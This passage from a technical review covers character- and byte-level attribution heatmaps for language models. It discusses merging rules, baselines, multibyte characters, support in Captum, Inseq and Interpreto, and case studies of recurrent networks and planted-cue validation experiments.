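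Only the sum preserves the completeness of integrated gradients. If the two spaces in the phrase score zero, the letter scores add up to 1.00, and so do the three word sums. The means add up to 0.17, the maxima to 0.64 and the absolute sums to 1.60. With a real model, a space may have a nonzero score, so a tool that colours only words has to add that score to a neighbouring word or lose part of the total.

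The choice therefore depends on the question. The sum of integrated gradients is the natural measure of how much a word contributed to the output. The maximum may be more useful for finding where in the text a model is most sensitive, since it doesn't favour long words. Summing absolute values is risky because it also adds up noise. If every letter has a random error of +0.01 or −0.01, the errors in a 15-letter word typically add up to about 0.04 when their signs are kept, but to 0.15 when their absolute values are summed.

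Researchers make this choice in different ways. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) compared heatmaps with the words that people marked as important, and gave each word the highest score among its subword tokens. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) used word scores to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories, and added up the token scores for each word. With the letter scores in the table, taking the maximum would rank "bad" above "extraordinarily", and adding the scores would reverse the order.

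Sarti and colleagues used a third rule in a study of Turkish job titles. For a title of several tokens, such as "bilim insanı" (scientist), they took the score of the first token. In a character-level model, the same rule would give the whole title the score of its first letter, "b".

Where positive and negative scores may cancel, it helps to report direction and size separately. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of a dementia classifier, does this for tokens that occur many times. It averages a token's signed scores to show whether the token tends to support the diagnosis, and their absolute values to show how strong its effects are. A word's score could likewise be reported as both the sum of its letters' scores and the sum of their absolute values.

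#### Merging the entries of an embedding

Gradient methods need another merging step before this one because they score every entry of an embedding. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the two usual ways to merge these scores, which are to take their mean or to take their L2 norm, as the gradient norm does.

For gradient×input, the mean is the dot product divided by the number of entries, so both rank the units in the same order. The L2 norm removes the sign. In the three-character example, the first character's gradient×input score of −0.54 would become +0.54, so a character that lowered the output would look like one that raised it.

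With norms, the order of the two merging steps also matters. If two letters have two-entry scores of (0.3, −0.1) and (−0.3, 0.1), adding the letters first gives (0, 0), so the word scores zero. Taking norms first gives each letter 0.32 and the word 0.63. Two papers that both report "the L2 norm per word" may therefore have computed different things. Sarti and colleagues describe aggregation as a fundamental but often overlooked step.

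#### Scoring the whole word directly

A program can score a word by removing the whole word and measuring the effect, instead of adding up its letter scores. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (2019) gives a reason to prefer removal. It tested sentence scores by deleting the highest-scoring sentence and measuring how far the model's output fell. Methods that could score only words, and so had to add up the word scores, did poorly. The paper attributes this to word scores that were already inaccurate, with adding them up increasing the error.

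Speech models also take inputs much finer than words. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) reports that agreement between explanations never exceeded 0.6 after fine-grained scores were merged into word scores, although merging was expected to smooth out small variations. Altering whole words gave much more reliable scores on word-based tasks. Reliable here means that the scores stay similar when the type of input features changes, so reliable scores may still be unfaithful. A score for a whole word also can't show which of its letters mattered.

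### What stands for a missing letter

Integrated gradients and occlusion both need something to put in place of a letter. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual choices, such as zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks, give the model input unlike what it saw in training. The change in output then partly reflects how the model reacts to unfamiliar input.

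The simplest baseline is an all-zero embedding, which Chiang and Lee used for integrated gradients. It doesn't represent any character, so it may be closer to the embedding of "e" than to that of "x".

Padding is filler that brings short texts up to a common length. Programs normally make the model ignore it, so its embedding gets little or no training as part of a text. Captum's class for occluding language-model inputs marks every position as real text, so if a user chooses padding as the baseline, the model processes symbols it normally ignores.

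Word-based tools often use the "unknown" symbol as the baseline instead. A byte-level model can represent any text without such a symbol, so even if its embedding table has a row for one, training may never have adjusted that row. In Captum's *Utilities*, the default baseline is the unit with ID 0, on the assumption that this is commonly the unknown token. The byte-level model ByT5 shifts all byte values up by 3 to make room for three special symbols, as a Hugging Face code example shows, so its ID 0 is one of those symbols. In a custom character-level model, ID 0 might be the letter "a", and the heatmap would then show the effect of changing each letter to "a".

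A space is a common character in training text, but it also marks a word boundary. Replacing the "a" in "bad" with a space gives "b d", so the score combines the effects of losing a letter and adding a word boundary. Integrated gradients multiply by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a baseline of spaces, that difference is zero at every space in the text, so all spaces score exactly zero, even if the model relies on them to identify words.

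Madsen and colleagues address this problem by training the model with a mask symbol that stands for missing information. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learned to restore texts in which the mask replaced anywhere from none to all of the tokens, so masked inputs resemble its training data. They report that its benchmark results come within about 10% of the average for open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

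This remedy has a drawback when the unit is a letter. The model can easily infer the missing "i" in "extraord▢narily", so masking it hardly changes the output and the letter scores close to zero. The score measures the information the letter adds to the surrounding text, which is often none in a long word. Madsen and colleagues tested tokens, not letters.

ByT5 also has trained masks, which use the top of its ID range (258, 257 and so on). These IDs correspond to byte values 255 and 254, which never occur in valid UTF-8, so they can't be confused with text. But each mask replaces a stretch of bytes in training, so the model has learned to treat it as a gap of unknown length. Replacing a single letter with a mask doesn't quite match that training.

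Miglani and colleagues recommend baselines that fit the context, such as another city in place of "Palm Coast", or a set of alternatives. For a letter, this means averaging over other letters, but such replacements have their own problems.

### Changing a single letter

Occlusion gives a single number for the effect of changing a letter, but the change can have three different results. The word may remain easy to recognise, as with "extraordinrily". It may become a misspelling with no obvious meaning, as when "bad" becomes "bd". Or it may become another word, as when deleting the last letter of "hate" gives "hat" or replacing the last letter of "not" gives "now".

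Suppose a classifier adds 1 to its negative score for each word it recognises in "extraordinarily bad". It still recognises "extraordinarily" with any one letter missing, but recognises "bad" only when all three letters are present. Every letter of "extraordinarily" then gets an occlusion score of 0, and every letter of "bad" gets 1. The letter scores add up to 0 for the first word and 3 for the second, although removing either word lowers the output by 1.

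Shapley values avoid this error because they also measure each letter's effect when other letters are missing. They would give each letter of "bad" a third of a point and each letter of "extraordinarily" a fifteenth. But computing them requires many runs of the model, most of them on scrambled fragments that it never saw in training.

Averaging over many replacements makes the result depend less on one arbitrary letter, but it mixes different kinds of change. Replacing the "b" in "bad" gives another English word for at least ten of the 25 other letters, including "dad", "had", "mad" and "sad". A classifier might treat "sad" as equally negative, so that replacement would score near zero even though it changes the word. No replacement in "extraordinarily" produces another word, so its average reflects only misspellings, unlike the average for "bad".

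A language model can also suggest the replacements. Inseq offers one such method, ReAGent, which repeatedly replaces important tokens with plausible alternatives, according to *Recent Releases of inseq*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the library's release notes. In the middle of a word, however, the most plausible letter is usually the one already there.

Deleting a character also shifts every later character one position to the left, and in models that process bytes in patches it can move a patch boundary. Replacing the character keeps the positions fixed, so comparing the two results helps estimate how much of the deletion's effect comes from the shift.

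### Characters that take several bytes

In a byte-level heatmap, the Chinese character 猫 (cat) has three cells, one for each byte. Most simple emoji take four bytes, but an emoji of a family of three can take 18, because it joins three figures with invisible characters. The accented letter "é" takes two bytes, 195 and 169. In Unicode, writers can also build it from a plain "e" and a separate accent, which takes three bytes and looks the same on the screen.

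The UTF-8 bytes of a Chinese character don't have separate meanings for a reader. The bytes of 猫 (cat) are 231, 140 and 171, and changing the last one to 170 gives 猪 (pig). Of the 255 possible replacements for that last byte, 63 give another Chinese character and the other 192 produce invalid UTF-8. An average over all replacements would therefore mostly measure how the model reacts to invalid UTF-8.

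The usual remedy is to merge the scores of each character's bytes, or to replace all of its bytes together in an occlusion test. Most people lose nothing by this, but someone studying how a model assembles characters from bytes would need the separate scores. Summing the scores preserves completeness. With unsigned scores such as gradient norms, however, the sum includes noise from three bytes for a Chinese character and only one for an English letter. This alone may make the Chinese characters look more important in a text that mixes the two scripts.

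Labels can also be wrong when a subword tokenizer splits a character over several tokens. Captum normally works out the labels from each token's position in the text. Its backup routine joins the pieces in pairs, which, according to a comment in the code, fails for characters split into three or more.

### The next character or the next word

A subword model may produce "good" in one step, so a heatmap can explain the word through a single score. A character-level model makes at least four predictions for the same word. For example, after "The film was " it might give "g" a probability of 0.2, then "o" 0.5, the second "o" 0.9 and "d" 0.98.

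A map for "g" shows the evidence for every candidate word that starts with "g", including "great" and "gripping". A map for "d" will probably highlight "goo" and very little of the text before it. Neither map explains why the model generated "good" as its description of the film.

For a whole word, the usual target is the logarithm of its probability, which is the sum of the logarithms for its characters:

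log P(good) = log P(g) + log P(o) + log P(o) + log P(d)

where each probability depends on the letters already written. Miglani and colleagues use the same sum for targets of several tokens. Signed gradient scores for the word are then the sums of the scores for its letters. This is not true of gradient norms, because gradients that point in opposite directions partly cancel.

The letters don't contribute equally. The derivative of a character's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, which here gives 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. The map for the whole word therefore depends mainly on the first two letters, where other characters still had substantial probability. To separate "good" from "goodness", the target should also include the space or full stop that ends the word.

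Adding up scores across outputs can also hide effects. Miglani and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and measured how each detail affected its predictions of three hobbies. The city scored 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These add up to −0.07, which would suggest that the city hardly mattered.

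Tools also differ in how they treat the letters that the model has just written. When Captum computes gradients for a later output token, it drops the scores of earlier output tokens and keeps only those of the prompt. In a character-level model, an explanation of the "d" in "good" would then leave out the scores on "goo", which may be most of the total, and the prompt scores would no longer add up to the change in output. Inseq lets users include the written text, and Sarti and colleagues recommend doing so in most cases.

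Inseq can help show why a model chose one output over another by explaining the difference between their probabilities. If the outputs differ in length, it aligns them from the right by default. In a character-level model, this pairs the "h" and "e" of "he" with the same letters in "she" and leaves out the "s", the letter that distinguishes them. Users can avoid this by specifying the pairs themselves.

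### Letters inside subword tokens

People may also want a letter heatmap for an ordinary subword model, for instance to find out why it miscounts the letters in a word. Gradients can't provide one, because they are taken with respect to the embeddings and the whole token "␣perplex" has only one embedding. They can't be taken further back because, as Miglani and colleagues note, the embedding lookup is not differentiable. No variable in the computation represents the "x" alone, so the model's output has no derivative with respect to it.

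In a character-level model, each letter has its own embedding and therefore its own gradient. Dividing a token's score equally among its letters would fill a letter heatmap without adding any information about the letters.

Occlusion works on letters, because a program can delete one from the text and run the model again. But the tokenizer then processes a different string. Miglani and colleagues give the example of a tokenizer that splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending". Deleting the "s" leaves "pending", which might be a single token. The deletion would then replace two embeddings with one and shift every later token by one position.

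The result still depends on both the tokenizer and the model. It shows how the output responds to that misspelling, not the letter's share of the original token's score. Converting the model to bytes, as Minixhofer and colleagues did, gives every letter an embedding, but a heatmap would then explain the converted model, not the original.

### What Captum, Inseq and Interpreto support

None of these three libraries has a dedicated mode for characters. Their gradient maps give one score per token, so they give one score per character or byte only if the model's tokenizer splits text that way. The table is based on their documentation and code as of the first half of 2026.

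| | Captum | Inseq | Interpreto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest unit in gradient maps | Tokenizer's unit | Tokenizer's unit | Tokenizer's unit |
| Smallest unit in occlusion | Any piece of text the user defines | Tokenizer's unit | Tokenizer's unit |
| Merging into words | User groups pieces before occlusion | Tools for subwords and for neighbouring units | Mean, maximum, minimum, sum or signed maximum |
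| Outputs to explain | Log-probability; occlusion also offers probability | Several, including probability, entropy and differences between outputs | Logit, probability or log-probability |

Captum is the most flexible tool for occlusion. Its template input lets users define each letter as a separate piece. The default baseline is an empty string, so Captum can delete single letters even from the input of a subword model. Users can also group the letters of a word so that they are deleted together. Each letter then receives the score of the whole group, so adding up the scores of the three letters in "bad" would count the word three times. Captum's gradient class accepts only tokens and adds up the scores over the entries of each embedding.

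Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* lists only log-probability and probability as targets for occlusion. Miglani and colleagues described custom targets such as entropy in 2023, but a note in the current code still lists support for them as a to-do.

One of Captum's convenience functions is unsuitable for characters because it returns the scores as a dictionary keyed by the text of each unit, so a repeated unit overwrites the earlier one. For "The perplexing cat sat on the mat.", a character-level model produces 34 scores and the dictionary keeps 18, one for each distinct character. The full list of scores is available separately. Inseq's release notes list a fix for duplicate tokens in a similar function.

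By default, Inseq takes the L2 norm over the embedding entries and then scales the scores at each step to add up to 1. According to the release notes, this makes all scores positive, even for integrated gradients. The developers chose this approach because an earlier study found it faithful for transformers and because it makes shares easy to compare. But the scores no longer show which characters counted against the output, and they lose completeness. Inseq's occlusion replaces each token with the unknown symbol by default, which is doubtful for byte-level models. Users can merge letters into words with Inseq's class for contiguous spans.

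Interpreto, a library for explaining Hugging Face models, offers tokens, words and sentences as units but nothing smaller than a token, according to Interpreto's *API*. For occlusion, it removes the whole unit. For gradients, it computes token scores and then merges them. Interpreto's *Saliency* page lists words as the default unit and the mean as the default merging rule, which would rank "bad" above "extraordinarily" in the earlier example. The two pages differ on whether the library multiplies gradients by the input by default. *Interpreto attribution tutorial*, by Jourdan and Poché, sets the merging rule explicitly in its word-level gradient examples, and users of character-level models are better off setting both the merging rule and input multiplication explicitly.

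## Case studies of character-level recurrent networks

The best-known character heatmaps date from 2015 to 2019, when researchers still commonly used recurrent networks to model text one character at a time. Some show the value of a single cell, and others show a gradient. Most relate to how far such a network can carry information through a text.

### Cells that track quotes, brackets and line length

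Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and in source code from the Linux kernel (6.2 million characters). Code is a good test of memory because every opening bracket needs a closing one, which may come hundreds of characters later.

An LSTM updates each memory cell m at character i by the rule

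mᵢ = f·mᵢ₋₁ + w·a

Karpathy and colleagues coloured each character by tanh(m), where m is the value stored in a memory cell, from red at −1 to blue at +1. One cell started each line at a high value and decayed slowly until the next line break, so it tracked the length of the line. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the brackets after an "if", and one grew stronger as code was indented more deeply.

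The paper doesn't explain how these cells were chosen or how many others were examined. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017), which applies the same approach to a GRU, describes the method simply as plotting individual cell activations. The networks' parameter counts suggest that each had several hundred cells, so the published examples may be a small and favourable selection.

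Karpathy and colleagues set out to show that such cells exist, and a selection of examples is enough to prove that. Their existence was in doubt because training passed gradients back through only 100 characters and might never have found a long-range solution. Yet the quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters. They suggest that the cell learned from shorter quotations and generalised to longer ones.

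A few coloured passages are weak evidence for the label "quotation cell". In a novel, speech differs from narration in its vocabulary and verb tenses as well as its punctuation, and a cell could respond to any of these. To justify the label, someone would have to count how often the cell is on inside quotations and off outside them over a large amount of text, including quotations that read like narration.

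The heatmaps also don't show whether the network uses the cells. Karpathy and colleagues tested the memory of the network as a whole by comparing it with a model that predicts each character from only the 20 before it. Their best recurrent network had a lower prediction error on *War and Peace* (1.077 against 1.195), and an LSTM also did better on the code (0.84 against 0.889). In the novel, the LSTM was distinctly better at predicting line breaks, which come about every 70 characters.

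They then grouped the closing braces in the code by their distance from the matching opening brace. At distances of up to 20 characters, the LSTM was only slightly better than the 20-character model. Its advantage grew up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. This comparison is good evidence of memory because it measures how the network's predictions change with the distance over which it has to remember.

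Karpathy and colleagues remark that the line-length cell seems well suited to predicting line breaks, but they don't report holding the cell at a constant value to see whether those predictions get worse. A test like that is needed to link these results to a particular cell.

### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found their unit more systematically. They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, a total of 38 billion bytes. Training took about a month on four graphics processors. They gave the model no labels marking reviews as positive or negative.

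Radford and colleagues then ran labelled reviews through the finished model and trained a linear classifier on the states of all 4,096 units after the last byte. They used a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero, which favoured solutions with few units. When they inspected the weights, they found that a single unit corresponded to sentiment.

On a standard set of IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this one unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly. All 4,096 units together reached 92.88%, and the best earlier system had reached 94.09%. The label "sentiment unit" is much better supported than the label "quotation cell", because these figures cover a whole test set, including the reviews that were misclassified.

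Radford and colleagues conclude from the small gap that the unit holds almost all the information about sentiment that the model retains. This doesn't follow, because other units may hold the same information. Training a classifier on the remaining 4,095 units would test the claim. If that classifier also reached about 92% accuracy, the model would be storing sentiment in many places, and a heatmap of one unit would show only one of them.

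Radford and colleagues' heatmaps colour each character green or red by the value of the unit, which they describe as a running estimate of local sentiment. They drew the six examples at random from 100 high-contrast reviews, so the maps probably look more striking than those of typical reviews. The model's results were less impressive on longer documents, which they attribute to its focus on the last few sentences.

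"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" also tests the effect of holding the sentiment unit at +1 or −1 at every step as the model generates reviews. It prints five random samples for each setting. The positive samples include "Best hammock ever!" All five negative samples contain complaints, although one begins with "Great little item."

Fixing the sentiment unit's value shows that the unit affects what the model writes, which an activation map cannot show. But Radford and colleagues don't report how often this works. Their training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews, so a positive sample would be unsurprising even without the intervention, and the five negative samples provide most of the evidence. A stronger test would be to generate hundreds of reviews at each setting, label them with a separate classifier and compare the results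 with reviews written when the unit is not fixed or when a different unit is fixed.

### Searching for patterns of hidden states

In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) examined networks trained on text, DNA and music. For text and DNA, they found that single hidden states rarely had a clear meaning, with a few exceptions such as quotes, brackets and commas. The quotation and bracket cells are therefore among the easiest to interpret, and a cell picked at random will probably show a much less clear pattern.

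The LSTMVis tool works with groups of states. It plots each state as a line that rises and falls along the text. It avoids the usual heatmap of all the states over time because hundreds of rows are unreadable and neighbouring rows look related even though their order means nothing.

In LSTMVis, the user selects a stretch of text, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold, such as 0.3. The tool finds every state that stays above the threshold throughout the selection. The user can narrow this group by requiring the states to be below the threshold just before or just after the selection. LSTMVis then searches the whole dataset for other stretches in which many of the same states are active, and shows the top 50, ranked by the number of active states they share with the selection. Ties go to the stretch with fewer additional active states.

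Strobelt and colleagues tried this on an artificial language of brackets and digits, in which each digit gives the current nesting depth, up to four levels. They selected "(4", the start of a passage at the fourth level. Several states were active there, and the matches were other fourth-level passages of various lengths. The digits made the matches easy to check.

The example in ordinary English used a network that processes whole words. Selecting a noun phrase returned matches that were almost all noun phrases, although many began with different words. This is better evidence than a single coloured passage, because a wrong guess about what the states represent should produce matches that don't fit it.

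The search returns the passages that most resemble the selection, so it can reveal states that turn on in unexpected places, but it won't list the noun phrases in which those states stay off. Strobelt and colleagues state that the tool can't confirm or deny a hypothesis. To follow up on the noun phrases, they worked outside the tool to compute the pattern of active states for every noun and verb phrase in an annotated dataset, and found that the two types formed largely separate groups.

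### Gradient maps of an autocomplete model

Madsen (2019), in *Visualizing memorization in RNNs*, argues that activation maps are the wrong tool for comparing how well networks remember. He was responding to a paper that introduced the Nested LSTM, in which a second LSTM manages the memory cell of the first. The paper used maps of individual cells to compare this design with others. Madsen accepts that such maps can identify what a cell responds to. But the result of a comparison depends on which cells the researcher selects, because a cell that tracks quotations will show a longer memory than one that tracks word endings.

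A gradient map avoids this choice because it relates the output directly to the input. In an interview for Practical AI's *Visualizing and understanding RNNs*, Madsen called this "external" visualisation and said he wanted a method general enough to compare very different architectures.

He chose autocomplete as the task. The network receives text one character at a time and, at every character, predicts the whole word that the character belongs to. At the space before a word, it predicts the word from the preceding text alone. People can judge a predicted word more easily than a single predicted letter. The text came from text8, a standard sample of Wikipedia, in sequences of up to 200 characters. The networks chose from about 16,000 frequent words.

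| Model | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Parameters in the recurrent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 52.01% | 2.1170 | 4.3 million |
| LSTM | 51.40% | 2.1713 | 5.8 million |
| Nested LSTM | 47.10% | 2.4950 | 5.8 million |

For any position in the text, Madsen took the logit of the correct word and computed the norm of its gradient with respect to each earlier character. He calls this score connectivity. It measures how sensitive the logit is to each character, which is different from how much that character contributed to it.

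In one example, the word "grammar" occurs twice. The first time, the GRU, the LSTM and the Nested LSTM all needed at least four of its letters to suggest it. The second time, the GRU needed only one letter, while the other two still needed at least four. At the start of "grammar", the GRU's gradients were mainly on earlier words, and they shifted to the word's own letters as the network processed more of them.

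Karpathy and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness in their LSTM. When it failed to predict the letters of a name such as "Mary", it almost always failed the same way when the name appeared again, even though the earlier mention should have helped.

In another example, the networks had received only the first letter of "schools". The LSTM's gradients were spread over words from almost the entire sequence, yet its suggestions were far from correct and had little to do with those words. Madsen infers that this LSTM was capable of long-term memorisation but not of long-term contextual understanding.

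He also measured how each network's accuracy varied with the number of letters it had seen of the current word. The GRU was more accurate than the LSTM when they had seen few or no letters, but less accurate once they had seen more. This difference barely shows in their overall accuracies, which are only 0.61 percentage points apart.

Madsen warns that his observations may not hold for other data or training settings. In the interview, he said it would be wrong to conclude that GRUs are better at long-term memorisation in general. Karpathy and colleagues' results support his caution, since neither the GRU nor the LSTM was consistently better in their comparison.

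### Gradients as evidence of memory

In the "schools" example, if the gradient at an early letter isn't zero, then a small change to that letter's embedding would change the logit, so some information from that position reaches the output. Madsen's inference is right to that extent. But there are two reasons to doubt that the map shows whether the LSTM used that information.

The map shows which letters affect the logit of "schools", but the LSTM suggested other words, and different letters may have led to those suggestions. The mismatch Madsen noticed could therefore arise even in a network that used its context well. A map of the logit for the top suggestion would be a fairer comparison.

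A logit can also change without affecting the prediction, because adding the same amount to the logits of all 16,000 words leaves every probability unchanged. If the early letters mostly moved all the logits up or down together, the map would show strong connectivity even if the suggestions stayed the same. Taking the gradient of the difference between two words' logits, such as "schools" and the top suggestion, removes this shared shift.

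Gradient norms can also miss information that the network has stored. Suppose an opening quotation mark writes tanh(3) ≈ 0.995 into an empty cell, and the gates then keep that value unchanged for 200 characters. Without the quotation mark the cell would hold 0, so its value still clearly shows that the quotation mark occurred. But tanh is nearly flat at 3, with a slope of about 0.01. If the gates are also insensitive to small changes, the gradient at the quotation mark is close to zero and the gradient map is almost blank there, even though an activation map of the cell would clearly show the stored value.

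The article reports no deletion test, which would be the obvious check. For "schools", one could replace the early words with neutral text and see whether the LSTM's suggestions change. For "grammar", one could replace only the first occurrence. If the GRU then needed four letters again, the earlier mention must have helped it, but if it still needed only one, the surrounding topic was enough.

The accuracy figures support the claim that the GRU used previous words more effectively, and they are better evidence than the maps because they cover many predictions and don't depend on gradients. But they don't show how far back the useful words were. When no letters of the current word are available, a network might do well by relying on just the word before it. Grouping predictions by distance, as Karpathy and colleagues did for closing braces, would show whether the GRU relied on just that word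 or also on earlier ones.

Researchers can also test a network's memory directly. *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data* (2018) trained LSTMs to repeat items from earlier in their input and found that some neurons counted time steps. LSTMs trained on natural language could recall items from much longer sequences than those trained on other sequential data. How much a network remembers therefore depends on its training data as well as its architecture, which is another reason not to rank the GRU and the LSTM using one dataset.

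### Gradients of the training loss

*RNNbow* (Cashman, Patterson and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool whose gradient display looks similar to a saliency heatmap but shows how a recurrent network learns. The paper demonstrates the tool on a simple character-level network with 100 hidden units, trained on Linux code in batches of 25 characters.

Madsen differentiated the score of a word with respect to the input characters. Cashman and colleagues differentiate the training loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are, with respect to W, the matrix that carries the hidden state from one character to the next. Every position shares the same W, so ordinary training adds up the contributions from all positions. RNNbow keeps them separate:

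∂L/∂W = sum of G(t, j) over all t and all j ≤ t

G(t, j) is the part of the gradient that comes from the error at character t and passes back to the use of W at character j. The tool draws a bar under each character j and divides it into shades by how far ahead the error occurred, up to five steps. A tall bar means that this step contributed a lot to correcting the weights, not that the character mattered to a prediction.

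Each step back multiplies the gradient by W and by the slope of tanh, so the contributions usually shrink. At a factor of 0.5 per step, about 3% would remain after five steps. Cashman and colleagues found that the gradient became negligible after 2 to 5 characters. Early in training, nearly all of each bar came from errors at most two steps ahead, but the share from more distant errors grew later. A developer can use the bars to spot early signs that a network isn't learning long-range patterns.

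A trained network can retain information across more characters than these gradients span. Karpathy and colleagues' quotation cell worked across 230 characters, although gradients travelled back at most 100 characters during training.

RNNbow's bars also depend on whether the prediction was right. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks as the probability of the correct character approaches 1, so RNNbow shows almost nothing for a confident correct prediction, even if the network relied heavily on earlier characters. The largest gradient that Cashman and colleagues recorded came from a mistake inside a "for" loop, where the network predicted "a" instead of an opening bracket.

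## Experiments in which the responsible characters are known

In the case studies of recurrent networks, nobody knew which characters the model had used, so nobody could tell whether a heatmap was wrong. Madsen's map for "schools" looked odd, for example, but it may have correctly shown which letters the LSTM used. To test a heatmap, researchers can add a symbol to the training texts so that it predicts the label, train a model and check whether the heatmap highlights the symbol. They can also use words in which linguists have marked the decisive letters, such as the "s" that makes a Spanish noun plural. This avoids artificial text, but the model may have learned a different rule from the one the linguists marked.

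The 2026 paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines a faithful attribution as one whose scores predict the effect of altering the input, provided that training prepared the model for such alterations. This gives planting another advantage, because deleting a planted symbol leaves an ordinary word and so comes closer to meeting that condition than deleting a letter does.

### Contextual decomposition

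Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018) used both kinds of answer key in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*. They trained networks to label grammatical features of single words, such as number, gender and tense, in Finnish, Spanish and Swedish. The networks received each word letter by letter, without the sentence around it. To score the letters, the researchers used contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) had developed in *Beyond Word Importance* for LSTMs that process whole words.

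The user first chooses a set of characters, which can be one letter or several. The method then splits every value z in the network into two parts:

z = β + γ

β comes from the chosen characters and γ from everything else. A weighted sum is easy to split, because each term belongs to one letter. Functions such as tanh are harder, since tanh(β + γ) is not the sum of tanh(β) and tanh(γ). Contextual decomposition adds the parts in every possible order, records how much the result changes as each part arrives, and averages the changes. With two parts, the share of β is

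½[tanh(β) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(β + γ) − tanh(γ)]

If β and γ are both 3, the output is almost exactly 1 and each part gets a share of 0.5. The gradient would be close to zero for both parts, because the slope of tanh at 6 is only about 0.00002. Deleting one part would also have little effect, lowering the output by only 0.005.

Godin and colleagues avoided gradients for this reason, arguing that gradients are not trustworthy in networks with strongly saturating functions such as tanh. This argument applies to their bidirectional LSTM, which has such functions, but not to their convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters along the word and uses ReLU. They computed no gradient maps for comparison, so their results can't show that contextual decomposition works better than gradients.

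An LSTM's gates multiply values, which creates terms that involve both the chosen characters and the rest. Murdoch and colleagues count these terms in γ, so β covers only what the chosen characters contribute by themselves. β and γ add up to the actual output, but the division between them is approximate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that the method therefore can't compute the exact effect of a particular word.

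Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on words. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", it marked "favorite" as positive, while gradient×input, integrated gradients and two other methods did not. They also compared word scores with the weights of a simple linear classifier on film reviews, and found a correlation of 0.76 for contextual decomposition and 0.72 for integrated gradients. But the linear classifier is a different model, so this agreement is weak evidence about what the LSTM computed.

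### A planted character of varying reliability

Godin and colleagues began by adding an artificial character to the start of some Spanish words labelled singular or plural. They added it to singular words with probability p and to plural words with probability 1 − p. At p = 1, the character perfectly identifies singular words, while at p = 0.5 it carries no information about the label, so the network has to rely on the word itself.

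They trained CNNs with p set to values from 1 down to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They added the character to every singular word in the test set, which had 112 word-feature pairs, and counted how often it had the highest score in the word.

At p = 1, the CNN labelled all of these words correctly and the planted character always had the highest score. As p fell, the word's own singular ending had the highest score more often, and at p = 0.5 the planted character no longer mattered.

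Varying the reliability makes the test harder to pass by accident. A method that always coloured the first letter would get a perfect result at p = 1, but it would keep colouring that letter at p = 0.5. Values in between, such as p = 0.8, are less informative because the network could combine the planted character with the ending in many ways, and Godin and colleagues had no separate measure of how much it relied on each. They ran this test only on the CNN, so it doesn't validate the method for their LSTM.

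### Endings marked by linguists

For natural cues, Godin and colleagues used words that Silfverberg and Hulden had divided by hand into meaningful parts. For example, the Spanish word "económicas" (economic) consists of the stem "económic", an "a" for the feminine and an "s" for the plural. It gives two word-feature pairs, one for gender and one for number. Godin and colleagues kept only the features that belong to particular letters.

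| | Finnish | Spanish | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated word-feature pairs | 278 | 340 | 137 |
| Accuracy when always choosing the commonest label | 82.20% | 72.39% | 69.79% |
| CNN accuracy | 94.81% | 88.93% | 90.09% |
| Bidirectional LSTM accuracy | 95.13% | 89.33% | 89.45% |

The accuracies are for the full test sets and average over all the features.

If the annotated part of a word has two letters, the test scores every candidate set of two letters and checks whether the annotated set ranks near the top. When the candidates were consecutive letters, the annotated set was among the top two for 76% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the language and the network. When the candidates could be any letters in the word, the figure was above 67% for Spanish and Swedish and above 50% for Finnish.

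Some of this drop occurs because there are more pairs to rank. The Swedish word "kronor" (the currency) has a two-letter plural ending, "or". The word contains five pairs of consecutive letters but 15 pairs in total, so a random ranking would put "or" in the top two 40% of the time among consecutive pairs and 13% of the time among all pairs. The results are well above these levels.

A rule that always picks the end of the word would be a tougher comparison. Many of the annotated parts are endings, and in "económicas" the last two letters are the answers to both questions. Godin and colleagues don't report how often such a rule would match, so it's hard to say how much of the 76% to 93% reflects the networks' computations and how much reflects grammatical information coming at the ends of words in these languages.

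### What a mismatch means

When the highest-scoring letters aren't the annotated ones, the explanation may have failed, or the network may have used another valid cue. Godin and colleagues found several cases where the network appears to have used another valid cue. In Swedish, "na" appears only after certain plural endings, so it reliably indicates the plural even though the annotators assigned the plural to other letters. Many Spanish feminine nouns end in "-dad" or "-ión" instead of "-a", and both networks gave high scores to parts of these endings.

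The Finnish word "olivat" (were) is harder to interpret. The CNN's highest score was on the "i", which marks the past tense. The LSTM also labelled the word correctly, but its highest score was on the "v" in "-vat", the ending for "they", which can't by itself distinguish past from present. The ending could still help by showing that the word is a verb with a tense, since the network also had to recognise words that have none. The score could equally be an error of the method, which Godin and colleagues hadn't checked on the LSTM.

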